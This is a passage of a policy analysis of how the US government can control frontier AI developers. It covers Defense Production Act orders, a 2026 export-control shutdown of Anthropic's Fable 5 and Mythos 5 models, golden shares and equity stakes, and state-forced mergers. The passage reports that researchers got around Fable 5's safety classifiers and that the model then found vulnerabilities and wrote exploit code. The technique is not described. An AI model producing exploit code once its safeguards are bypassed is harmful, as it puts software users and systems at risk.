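The easiest order for the government to defend would require Anthropic to supply the Claude it already sells, on its usual terms, ahead of other customers, which is an ordinary use of the Act. The Pentagon wanted more than that in February. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers two demands that would be harder to defend. Officials could require the same model without the contractual limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, or require Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove its restrictions.

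The dispute over contractual limits depends on what counts as the product. The government would argue that removing the limits changes the contract but not the model's weights. The Act also lets the president require a contract from anyone he finds "capable of" performing it, which doesn't obviously limit him to what a company already sells. Anthropic would reply that it sells a service with limits, so Claude without them is a new product. The Commerce Department's rules would help Anthropic, because they allow a company to reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. But Commerce could rewrite those rules. Rozenshtein finds that the statute's ambiguities could support either side.

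A retrained Claude looks much more like a new product. The government could argue that retraining is a service under the Act, whose definition of "services" includes the development of critical technology. Courts might still reject this argument under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress before the executive claims a power of great economic or political importance.

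Past uses of the Act partly support each side. In March 2020 Trump used it to order General Motors, a carmaker, to accept a contract for ventilators. But GM had already begun working on ventilators with another company, so no court had to decide whether it could refuse. An expert interviewed for Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* said no government had used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), of the law firm Jones Walker, described the attempt to redesign Claude's safeguards as probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history.

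A lab that removed safeguards under an order might also have to pay for any resulting harm. In the 1960s chemical companies made the herbicide Agent Orange to the military's specifications, under contracts backed by the Act. They later paid to settle veterans' claims. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the Act might give such companies a defence in court but did not oblige the government to reimburse them.

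Officials would also face a practical problem, because the power to require contracts does not cover employment contracts and researchers who objected to retraining Claude could resign.

The government's case for forcing a developer to supply a retrained model therefore looks weak, while the argument over contractual limits could go either way. No court has ruled on either question because the administration had apparently dropped the idea by 27 February, Lawfare reported.

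### A licence requirement by letter

The Bureau of Industry and Security usually controls exports through a public list of the goods, software and technology that need a licence. But it can also write to a single company and tell it that a particular export now needs a licence because of who might use it or how. The requirement applies as soon as the company receives the letter, and the company can't make the export until officials grant a licence. The bureau doesn't have to publish the letter or invite comments, and a competitor can keep selling a similar product until it receives a letter too.

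In August 2022 the chipmaker Nvidia received such a letter about sales of its best AI chips to China. About six weeks later, Commerce turned the restriction into a general rule. Officials can therefore use a letter to act quickly while they write a rule, but they are not required to write one.

The controls also apply inside the United States. If a company in California shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export, because the engineer could take the knowledge abroad. The usual rules exempt permanent residents and refugees, but Anthropic says the June 2026 directive applied to "any foreign national", which sounds broader.

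The concept of a deemed export suits an employee who can read a model's code or copy its weights. It suits a customer less well, because someone who uses Fable 5 sees its answers but never receives the model. Commerce has in the past treated the use of software on somebody else's server as a service rather than an export. In its statement, Anthropic mentions only "national security authorities", so it is unclear which rule Commerce relied on or how it dealt with this difficulty. Anthropic complied without asking a court to decide the question.

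A company that challenged an export-control letter in court would have little chance of a quick win. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies usually use to ask judges to overturn arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. The company can appeal inside the Commerce Department. In court, it can argue that officials violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded the statute, but it can't win just by showing that they misread the technical evidence. The Defense Production Act has no comparable exemption from court review.

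A constitutional claim like the one that succeeded before Judge Lin would probably still be possible, but the directive lasted 18 days, less time than Lin took to suspend the Pentagon's measures.

### From release to shutdown

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and block those that might help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and all but the best human experts, at finding and exploiting software flaws.

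Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. After the government learned of their report, Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

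The directive immediately barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It did not order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. But Anthropic had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Even a check that stopped 99 per cent of foreigners might not have helped. If 100 million tried to use Fable 5, a million would still get through. Companies can face civil penalties for export violations they didn't intend, and a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. Greenberg Traurig also warned businesses that foreign staff who never logged in to the models might still be reaching them through internal tools or automated agents that passed on their requests.

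On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a set of American organizations. Mythos 5 came back first because the government had approved the organizations using it, so officials were in effect choosing Anthropic's customers until Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

### The dispute over the reasons

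The letter did not explain the government's concern, and Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence. The directive is still defensible. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, so only safeguards kept the public from using its unusually strong hacking abilities. An official who hears on a Friday that someone has bypassed them can't know by that evening how serious the gap is. If it is serious, waiting a week may let criminals and foreign spies do irreversible damage, whereas an order that proves unnecessary loses the company some sales.

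That argument supports a pause better than it supports a ban on foreigners. The directive's terms would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 but barred a Canadian hospital's security team. The shutdown protected against American attackers only because Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones. The government may have used export controls simply because they were the fastest power available.

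Anthropic replied that the gap was small. In its tests, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If so, the directive denied foreigners almost nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model's safeguards perfect, and that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow gap would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an obvious interest in these conclusions and ran the comparison itself, but other researchers could repeat such tests fairly easily.

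Critics of the directive say nobody has shown that a technical agency took part in the decision. CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, was the natural candidate, but its only documented role in the dispute came during or after the review, when its researchers tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI would have given that opinion on 12 June, Commerce either didn't ask for it or overrode it. Classified advice from another agency, such as the National Security Agency, could also explain the decision without the public knowing.

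Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models. It wanted that power to come from a statute, with a transparent process "grounded in technical facts".

### How much control the directive gave

The control profile shows how much the directive differs from a typical priority order under the Defense Production Act, though neither gives the state any ownership.

| Question | June 2026 directive | Priority order for an existing model |
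|---|---|---|
| Which decisions? | Who may use two models; in practice, whether anyone can | Whose orders the company fills first |
| Know, forbid or direct? | Forbid | Direct |
| Before or after? | Three days after release | Usually after release |
| Fixed rule or at will? | Largely at will | The president decides when, but published rules govern the order |
| Can the company refuse or leave? | No, and courts can review very little | Only on listed grounds |
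| End date? | None | When the company has filled the order |

The directive was formally narrow, since Anthropic kept its other models, its board and its research plans. But customers lost all access to the two models, and so did Anthropic's foreign employees, which restricted some internal use as well. A lab whose best researchers are foreign could be hurt more by that restriction than by the lost sales.

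### The price of getting an order lifted

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the models no longer needed an export licence. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic's own post is more specific. For the immediate problem, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also flags more harmless coding requests by mistake. It then made four broader commitments:

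- The government gets expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help test them.
- Anthropic will quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and misuse, and will share its reports on threats before it publishes them.
- It will set up teams to work on shared government priorities and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.
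- It will work with the government and competitors on a voluntary security standard for the industry.

The classifier dealt with the flaw that Amazon's researchers had found in Fable 5's safeguards. The four commitments cover models that didn't exist yet, and some, such as computing power for government research, have little to do with that flaw. None has a published end date, so they may last far longer than the 18-day order.

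Anthropic would probably have made some of these commitments without government pressure, though nobody outside the talks can say which. It had cooperated with officials on testing for nearly two years, and had spent the previous ten weeks working with them on the approach behind Trump's June executive order. It described the commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. A common standard might also help the company by making another sudden order less likely.

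Still, the order put Anthropic in a weak position to refuse. If an order costs a developer $20 million a day and the developer expects it to last another 60 days, the developer would be better off accepting any conditions for lifting it that cost less than $1.2 billion. Because the order has no end date, officials can influence the developer's estimate of how long it will last by declining to give one. Officials can therefore use a power to forbid to get things they have no power to order directly.

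In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. That August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales in return for licences, although the export-control statute forbids charging a fee for a licence application.

Anthropic's promises are not written into statute, and no published penalty applies if the company breaks them. But Commerce could send another letter at any time, which gives Anthropic a strong reason to keep its promises. Congress could reduce this pressure by putting a short time limit on such orders and requiring officials to state the problem in each order and to lift the order once the company has fixed it.

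## Equity stakes and golden shares

The US government obtained a golden share in US Steel in June 2025, a stake in the rare-earths miner MP Materials in July, and shares in Intel in August, the same month Nvidia agreed to share its revenue from China with the government. A Council on Foreign Relations article counts about 30 federal deals of this kind and criticizes the administration's "elastic" reading of the law behind them. No frontier AI developer seems to be among the 30, but both Trump and OpenAI have raised the idea of such a deal.

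A state that buys into a company can choose from several instruments, and often combines them.

| Instrument | What it is | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Passive stake | Shares whose holder gives up most say over management | A share of gains and losses |
| Voting stake | Shares that the state may vote as it likes | A say in choosing directors and in mergers |
| Board seat | A right to appoint a director | Early information and one vote on strategy |
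| Warrant | A right to buy shares later at a fixed price | More of the gains, and sometimes a penalty if the company takes a certain decision |
| Golden share | A special share with a veto over listed matters | The power to stop those decisions |

Shareholders don't normally vote on whether to launch a product or close a plant, so even a large voting stake gives a state little say in such decisions. A director has more say, but the rest of the board can outvote one person, and under American law a director owes duties to the company even if the government appointed them. A golden share avoids these limits for the matters it lists, because the state can veto them. In the earlier Banzhaf example, the veto raised the state's voting power from 8 to 40 per cent without any new shares.

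### Intel: shares in place of conditions

Intel had won grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. Some of the money came from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, explains how the grants became shares. The government agreed to pay out $8.9 billion, and the Commerce Department would get up to 433.3 million new shares in return, at an average of $20.47, which was below the market price. About 275 million of them were for $5.7 billion that the government would pay early. The other 159 million went into escrow, and Intel releases them as the Secure Enclave money arrives.

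The government has promised to vote with Intel's board, with narrow exceptions. The Commerce Department can vote freely only on matters that would break the agreement, hinder Intel from carrying it out, or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the US government. Officials could try to interpret the last exception broadly, but it applies only to matters put to a shareholder vote.

The deal also includes warrants for another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. They expire after five years, and Commerce can use them only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which manufactures chips, falls below 51 per cent. At Intel's price of $56.28 in early November 2026, the government would have gained about $8.7 billion by using them, at the other shareholders' expense. The board may still sell the foundry, but the warrants are the closest thing to a veto in the deal because they make a sale much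 less attractive.

On 27 June 2026, 143 million shares were still in escrow, according to Intel's accounts for that quarter, so the government had received about 290 million. Those were worth roughly $16 billion at the November price. Phillips's figure of $24 billion for the same date in November includes the escrowed shares. Intel did not expect the warrants to become usable.

Intel had promised to hand over the escrowed shares at $20 each, so the promise became more expensive as Intel's stock price rose. In a single quarter, the company recorded a non-cash loss of $12.5 billion on it, which turned an operating profit of $1.8 billion into a large net loss.

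The government probably had more say over Intel before becoming a shareholder. Intel had to meet certain obligations to receive the money from its original grants. Under the new deal, Commerce agreed to treat most of those obligations as discharged, as far as the law allowed. A letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, posted on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2025), objected that Trump had taken the stake without conditions or safeguards for workers and taxpayers.

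The government's real power in the negotiations lay in what it might do if Intel refused the deal. Trump had called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign earlier that August. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) summarizes court documents obtained by WIRED, which include Intel's notes of a call from David Shapiro, a Commerce lawyer. He warned the company against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He accepted that the board could refuse, but said he could not predict the consequences. The board's minutes described the terms as unattractive, and the directors approved the deal two days later.

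Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, sued Intel's board and the Commerce Department in March 2026, arguing that the directors gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of grants. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026. If Paisner's account is right, the government could make Intel do something costly before owning any of the company.

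### US Steel: one share and a list of vetoes

President Biden blocked the sale of US Steel to a Japanese company, Nippon Steel, in January 2025. Trump let it go ahead that June on terms that included a golden share. The law firm Cravath describes a single Class G share, which the government can't sell and which earns it nothing. The state therefore has no ordinary equity in US Steel, but it can appoint one independent director and veto listed decisions. According to PublicSource, a news site in Pittsburgh, the list includes:

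- cutting the investment that Nippon promised, which was $11 billion by 2028
- changing the company's name or moving its headquarters
- closing or idling plants
- moving production or jobs out of the United States
- buying competing businesses

Trump personally holds the veto over U.S. Steel while he is in office, as The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* points out. The company needs written consent from him or his representative, and the power passes to federal agencies when he leaves office. In November 2025, Trump named William Kimmitt, a Commerce official, to exercise it. Trump's letter also gave the share a broader purpose, as a means to "oversee U.S. Steel's activities".

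The government has already threatened to use its golden share in US Steel. In September 2025, the company told about 800 workers in Granite City, Illinois, that their plant would stop processing steel slabs. It planned to keep paying them so it could argue that it was not closing the plant. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly phoned the chief executive and said that Trump would use his veto. US Steel reversed the decision within about two weeks, without a formal veto.

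At Intel, a similar decision would have stayed with the board.

| If the company wants to... | Intel | US Steel |
|---|---|---|
| Idle a plant | The board decides | The president can refuse |
| Move jobs abroad | The board decides | The president can refuse |
| Spend less than it promised | The deal lifted most of the conditions on its grants | The president can refuse |
| Move its headquarters | The board decides, and the state backs it in any shareholder vote | The president can refuse |
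| Sell most of its factories | The board decides, but the warrants make it expensive | The answer depends on what happens to the plants and jobs |

The government's Intel shares would be worth much more to an investor than its US Steel share, which can never pay a dividend, though the US Steel share would be more useful to a politician who cares about jobs in a particular town.

The government got its golden share in US Steel because it could block the sale to Nippon. Nippon accepted lasting limits on how it runs the company in exchange for permission to buy it, much as Anthropic made broader commitments while Commerce's export order was in force. But US Steel's limits are harder to get out of than Anthropic's commitments because they are in the company's charter.

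### MP Materials: a stake with a guaranteed price

MP Materials mines rare earths in California and makes magnets, which manufacturers need for electric motors and missiles. China dominates the market and can push prices low enough to ruin competitors. In its July 2025 deal with the company, the Pentagon therefore both bought shares and guaranteed prices.

According to the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University, the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, which it can convert into ordinary shares. It also guaranteed MP a price of $110 a kilogram for ten years for its main product, neodymium-praseodymium oxide, when the price in China was under $60. If MP sells 1,000 tonnes at $60, the Pentagon has to pay the other $50 a kilogram, or $50 million in all. Once MP's new magnet plant is running, the Pentagon also gets 30 per cent of any amount by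 which the market price exceeds $110.

The purchase commitment requires the Pentagon to ensure that all the magnets the plant makes in the ten years after its completion are sold, whether to the defence industry or to other buyers. The Pentagon also agreed to lend MP $150 million and received a warrant to buy more shares at an initial price of $30.03. If it converted all its convertible securities and exercised the warrant in full, it would own about 15 per cent of the company, according to *MP Materials lands multi-billion Pentagon deal*.

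The shares let taxpayers gain if the subsidy works, but wouldn't directly recover much of its cost, because a 15 per cent owner's share of a $50 million payment is only $7.5 million. The state's leverage comes mostly from its roles other than shareholder. Without the price guarantee, MP's revenue per kilogram could fall by almost half, so the company will want to stay on good terms with the Pentagon as the ten-year guarantee nears its end. Until then, the contract gives MP some protection from new demands.

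A similar deal for an AI developer might combine a small stake with guaranteed purchases of computing time, and the guarantee would deserve more scrutiny than the stake.

### British golden shares and the European Court

The British government made golden shares popular in the 1980s, when it was selling state companies but did not want a foreign buyer or a rival to take them over at once. Its golden share in the carmaker Jaguar capped any single holding at 15 per cent until the end of 1990, but ministers gave it up in October 1989, and Ford bought the company. Its share in the oil producer Britoil would have let the Treasury outvote BP after BP bought most of the company. In 1988 the government traded this power for promises about Britoil's work in Scotland.

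Other British golden shares have lasted. Those in Rolls-Royce, which makes engines for nuclear submarines, and the arms company BAE Systems still limit foreign influence.

The European Commission challenged several countries' golden shares because they discouraged investors from other member states. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against France and Portugal in 2002 and against Spain and Britain in 2003. The British case concerned BAA, which owned Heathrow airport. The government's golden share prevented any investor from holding more than 15 per cent of the voting shares and allowed the government to veto the sale of certain airports. Britain argued that these restrictions were ordinary company law and that investors had known about them when they bought their shares. The court disagreed, because the restrictions did not come from the normal operation of company law. A group led by Ferrovial,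 a Spanish company, bought BAA three years later.

Belgium won its case because its energy minister could oppose the sale of strategic gas pipelines only within 21 days, on the basis of the country's energy interests, and with reasons that a court could review. France lost because investors needed its minister's advance approval for large shareholdings in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine, and there were no published criteria for refusal. The court accepted that a state may protect its energy supply, but companies and investors had to be able to predict the state's decision and challenge it.

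American courts don't apply this test, and the US Steel share might well fail it because the grounds on which a president may refuse are unclear, even though the list of decisions is fairly clear. For an AI developer with a golden share in its charter, a veto over releases that lapsed after 21 days and that officials could use only for a stated security reason would be far less intrusive than an unconditional veto of the same scope.

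### One per cent in China

Chinese state bodies have taken special shares in units of several internet companies. The usual stake is 1 per cent, often in a subsidiary that holds important licences, and it comes with a board seat. In April 2021 a company owned by three state bodies bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese unit for 2 million yuan, then about $300,000, and appointed one of the unit's three directors. One of the buyer's owners was a fund that China's internet regulator had helped set up. The unit holds licences for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Weibo, a social media company, had made a similar deal in 2020, and a unit of Alibaba followed in 2023.

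No ordinary investor could buy 1 per cent of such a business for $300,000, so the company was in effect granting the state its seat.

Chinese regulators can already order a platform to delete material or have an app removed from app stores, so a board seat probably helps them most with timing. A regulator sees a product after the company has built it, while a director may hear about it at the planning stage. At an AI developer, that could mean learning of a training run months before there was anything to release. One director out of three can't outvote the others, but the others know that this director represents a state that can take away the company's licence, which gives the seat much more weight than it would have if a pension fund held it.

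### The proposals for AI companies

On 5 June 2026, Trump said the federal government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) describes a proposed public wealth fund to which OpenAI would donate shares. The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, while Anthropic was "sitting it out". Later in June, Trump argued that government stakes would make Americans rich (Hale, *'It would make 'em rich'*, 2026).

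In early July the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman was floating a more specific version, in which each leading AI company would give 5 per cent of its equity to an American sovereign fund (summarized in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). OpenAI was then waiting for the government's approval to launch GPT-5.6 widely. That delay can't have prompted the idea of donated shares, which was already public in early June, but it meant that OpenAI was discussing a gift of shares to a government that was deciding when it could sell its newest product.

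As of early December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have given the government any shares. The accord they signed in September covers safety controls and audits. The administration has since turned its attention to Nvidia. EconoTimes' *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal* (2026) reports that White House officials have urged serious consideration of a stake, but that Trump has not taken the proposal to the company. Nobody has disclosed a size, price or timetable. In *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, Primack (2026) commented that the time for objecting on free-market grounds had long passed.

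### Would the public gain?

Supporters of a public stake say AI could make a few companies enormously valuable while many people lose work. If the public owned part of those companies, it would share in the gains. Trump has suggested that people would also like AI better if they shared in its ownership.

A 5 per cent stake in a developer worth $1 trillion would be worth $50 billion, or about $150 for each American. The same stake in five such companies would be worth about $740 per person. These sums are modest, but if AI took over much of the economy and the companies became 20 times more valuable, the five stakes would be worth close to $15,000 per person.

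The government already has a claim on company profits through the federal corporate tax. At the 21 per cent rate, it takes $21 of every $100 in taxable profit, and a 5 per cent shareholder is entitled to about $4 of the remaining $79. Congress could raise about as much as that stake by increasing the tax rate by four percentage points, without the government owning any shares. The best argument for a stake is that fast-growing companies can go years without much taxable profit while their shares gain value. A stake also doesn't depend on a future Congress being willing to tax a powerful industry.

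A second argument for a stake is that it would align the interests of the state and the developers. If the government had stood to lose money when a model went offline, officials might have thought harder before the Fable 5 order. Critics object that a stake would give officials this financial reason to hesitate.

### A regulator that owns shares

*OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raised the question of regulatory conflicts as soon as the 5 per cent idea became public. If officials delayed a risky model and the delay cut the developer's value from $1 trillion to $980 billion, the state's 5 per cent stake would lose $1 billion. The fund's accounts would record that loss but not the harm that the delay prevented.

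Defenders can point out that the state already has this conflict, because a delay also reduces tax revenue. But tax applies to every company, so it gives officials little reason to prefer one developer to another. Share prices are also much more visible, and a president who boasts about one will probably find it harder to approve something that lowers it. In July 2026 Trump told CNBC that the government had made "60 or $70 billion" on Intel in eight months, though the paper gain at the June peak was about $52 billion.

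Nvidia would be the clearest case of a conflict of interest. The US government decides whether Nvidia may sell its best chips to China, and it is supposed to base that decision on national security. If it also owned a tenth of Nvidia, every licence it granted would tend to raise the value of its own shares.

The state could favour a company by influencing its customers as well as by setting rules. Shapiro told Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. Nvidia announced a $5 billion investment in Intel a few weeks after the government's deal. Nvidia had commercial reasons to invest, and the timing does not prove that the government influenced the decision, but competitors of a partly state-owned company will notice such investments.

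Developers may also feel that they have to offer the government shares if a rival has done so. The Commerce Department shut off Anthropic's two best models a week after Trump's remarks about stakes. Amazon's findings about Fable 5 explain the order, and nothing suggests it was connected to the remarks. But if OpenAI had already given the government 5 per cent, many people would have suspected a connection, and Anthropic's board might have decided that it was too dangerous not to offer a stake.

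Under Altman's version, the government would own the same percentage of every leading developer, so it would have much less reason to favour one over another. It would still have a reason to protect all of them from newcomers. If the fund held 5 per cent of five companies worth $3 trillion in total, its stake would be worth $150 billion, and a cheap new competitor that cut the companies' value by a tenth would cost it $15 billion.

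An independent fund with no votes and no contact with regulators would help too, if politicians left it alone. Norway's oil fund is the usual model for such proposals, but it invests only abroad, mainly to avoid overheating Norway's economy. This also means that Norwegian regulators aren't dealing with companies in the fund. An American fund for American AI companies would not have that advantage.

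Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. This is financially plausible, because if hostile regulation would halve a developer's value, giving away a 5 per cent stake pays for itself once it reduces the chance of such regulation by about ten percentage points. On this view, the stake gives the developer influence over the state rather than the reverse.

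### Is 5 per cent without votes control?

A 5 per cent stake without votes does not by itself give the state control. The state couldn't use the stake to delay a release, choose a director or demand to see a model. The company's control profile would look like that of the imaginary Alder.

An equity stake matters more when the state already has power over the company. A government that can delay a developer's releases has some power over it but no share of its returns, which a 5 per cent stake would provide. This probably wouldn't meet the accounting test of control, since the state would not be running the company, but officials could make money for the government through their use of regulatory powers, whether they used them well or badly.

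The terms of the shares also matter, because even a non-voting stake can come with a right to information or with warrants that make a particular decision expensive. For example, a developer could give the government warrants that can be exercised if the developer ever publishes its model weights. The developer would keep the formal right to publish them, but at Intel's scale, doing so could cost the other shareholders billions of dollars.

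A government's promise to remain a passive shareholder can also change. Intel warned investors in 2025 that the Commerce Department may amend its agreement with Intel, without the company's consent, to comply with future federal law. Congress could therefore require by law that the government vote its shares independently, which would make it a much more active shareholder even if Intel issued no new shares.

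## Mergers arranged or forced by the state

A state can change who owns an AI company without buying shares, by getting the company to merge with a rival. The table lists the methods by how much choice they leave companies, from most to least.

| Method | What the state does | What the companies still decide | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerate | Allows a merger that it could block | Whether to merge, with whom and at what price | American defence mergers of the late 1980s |
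| Signal | Warns that it will buy less | The same, though staying independent looks riskier | The "Last Supper", 1993 |
| Pay | Covers some of the cost of merging | The same, and they can turn down the money | Pentagon restructuring payments, from 1993 |
| Threaten | Makes the alternative worse than a merger | Some of the terms | RCA, 1919; Credit Suisse, 2023 |
| Legislate | Orders the merger by statute | Details, if they can agree on them | British railways, 1921 |

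The state has some power even when it merely allows a merger, because competition law normally lets a government challenge mergers between large rivals. Two leading AI labs that wanted to merge would need officials not to challenge the deal, and officials could ask for something in return.

### The Last Supper

In 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, invited the heads of the largest American defence contractors to dinner at the Pentagon. Norm Augustine, who ran Martin Marietta, recalls in WBUR's *The last supper* (2023) that Aspin told him he probably wouldn't like the reason for the dinner. The Cold War was over and the shrinking defence budget could not support all the companies, so Perry encouraged them to merge (Mullins, *The Myths of the Last Supper*, 2025). *The Distillation of the Defense Industry* (Air & Space Forces Association, 1998) reports that a 1993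 Pentagon study had concluded that the country needed two makers of fighter aircraft instead of five. But Aspin and Perry refused to choose which companies would survive.

The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) reports that the number of prime contractors has fallen from 51 to 5 since the 1990s. Between 1990 and 2020, the number of tactical missile makers fell from 13 to 3, and the number of surface warship builders from 8 to 2. The figure of 51 is less certain, because the Air & Space Forces Association used the same numbers in 1998 but started counting in about 1984 and had a slightly different final five. Some of the mergers therefore probably came before the dinner.

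Mullins, a former Pentagon adviser, argues that the industry would have consolidated anyway. Another official had given executives much the same warning in 1992, and she cites research that found defence mergers followed mergers in the wider economy more closely than they followed military spending. But figures in the Department of Defense report suggest that military spending did matter. Defence deals averaged $10–11 billion a year when budgets were falling, and $4.5 billion a year during the nine years of growth after the attacks of September 2001. Perry's warning at the dinner probably sped up a change that had already begun. He had that influence because the Pentagon was the main or only customer for much of what his guests made. A similar warning would be unlikely to make Anthropic and OpenAI merge, since they depend so little on the Pentagon's money.

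From July 1993 the Pentagon also offered to pay part of the cost of closing plants and laying off workers after a merger, a policy that critics called "payoffs for layoffs". GAO's *Defense Industry* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors, put the payments for seven deals at $315 million. The Pentagon estimated that those deals had already saved it a net $2.1 billion. The auditors agreed that costs had fallen but could not trace the savings to the price of any contract. Lockheed, for example, credited its merger with Martin Marietta for cutting 1,153 support jobs at one division in 1995, although before the merger it had already forecast 849 job losses there. The Pentagon had paid about $50 million towards that merger, which was worth around $10 billion, so the payments alone can't have persuaded the two companies to merge.

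By 2022 three companies supplied 90 per cent of American missiles. The Department of Defense said studies had not found a strong link between consolidation and higher prices, but it worried about weaker innovation and fragile supply. In 1998 the government had sued to stop Lockheed Martin from merging with Northrop Grumman, and Lockheed gave up the deal that July. Perry himself later called the consolidation unnecessary and undesirable.

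### How the Navy made a radio monopoly

The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) would probably not have existed without the US Navy, although the Navy never owned a share of it. In early 1919 the British Marconi company wanted exclusive use of a General Electric transmitter that could reliably send messages across the Atlantic. Britain already dominated undersea cables, and American naval officers feared it would dominate radio too. Howeth (1963), in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*, describes how two of them, Admiral Bullard and Commander Hooper, appealed to the patriotism of General Electric's directors. The directors broke off the sale, which left General Electric with a machine that had cost over $1 million to develop and had no other buyer, so it agreed to set up an American radio company around Marconi's American subsidiary.

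The pressure on Marconi's British directors was closer to a threat. They sold their shares in the subsidiary in September 1919, partly because they believed Congress might ban foreign control of radio stations in the United States. RCA was formed the next month. Its charter barred foreigners from the board, and Bullard attended board meetings to present the government's views.

The Navy soon found that it had little control over the company. RCA obtained a monopoly on sales of an essential vacuum tube and refused to supply rival radio operators, or shipowners who did not use its equipment or maintenance service. Hooper complained in December 1920, and a year later he told a senator that monopoly was "a very bad thing". By then the Navy was supporting a competitor, Federal Telegraph, in its plan for a radio link to China. In 1922 Federal ran short of money and put the Chinese project into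 a joint company 70 per cent owned by RCA.

### A weekend in Switzerland

In March 2023 customers were withdrawing money from Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, so quickly that it might not have survived another week. Officials wanted the largest bank, UBS, to buy it before markets opened on Monday. They had also prepared for a forced restructuring and for temporary state ownership, either of which could have left Credit Suisse's shareholders with nothing. On Sunday 19 March UBS agreed to pay 3 billion francs, about 40 per cent of Credit Suisse's market value on Friday.

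The government used emergency powers to let the deal go ahead without a vote by either bank's shareholders. It also promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses on certain assets beyond the first 5 billion, which UBS would bear. UBS gave up that guarantee in August 2023.

The most disputed part of the rescue was an order from the financial regulator, FINMA, for Credit Suisse to write off about 16.5 billion francs of bonds that it could write off in a crisis. Shareholders normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything, but here the shareholders received 3 billion francs and these bondholders got nothing. In October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the order was unlawful because the conditions for a write-off in the bonds' terms had not been met and the emergency decree was not a sufficient legal basis. The ruling did not undo the merger. FINMA and UBS appealed.

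UBS's takeover of Credit Suisse ended the immediate crisis but left the Swiss state with a much larger company to regulate. UBS is now the country's only giant bank, with a balance sheet about twice Switzerland's annual output. In June 2025 the government proposed rules that would require UBS to hold about $26 billion more capital, and UBS campaigned against them.

### Grouping the railways by statute

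Britain's Railways Act 1921 put about 120 railway companies into four groups. The state had controlled the railways during the First World War, and ministers did not want to return to what they saw as wasteful competition. Companies could negotiate the terms within their group, but a tribunal would set the terms if the companies failed to agree. Most of the mergers took effect by the start of 1923. Shareholders received shares in the new companies, and the state took none.

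The Act also required a second tribunal to set charges that would let the companies earn roughly what they had earned in 1913. They never earned that much, partly because they lost traffic to lorries and buses. When the government nationalized the railways in 1948, it had to take over four large companies instead of 120.

### A single American lab

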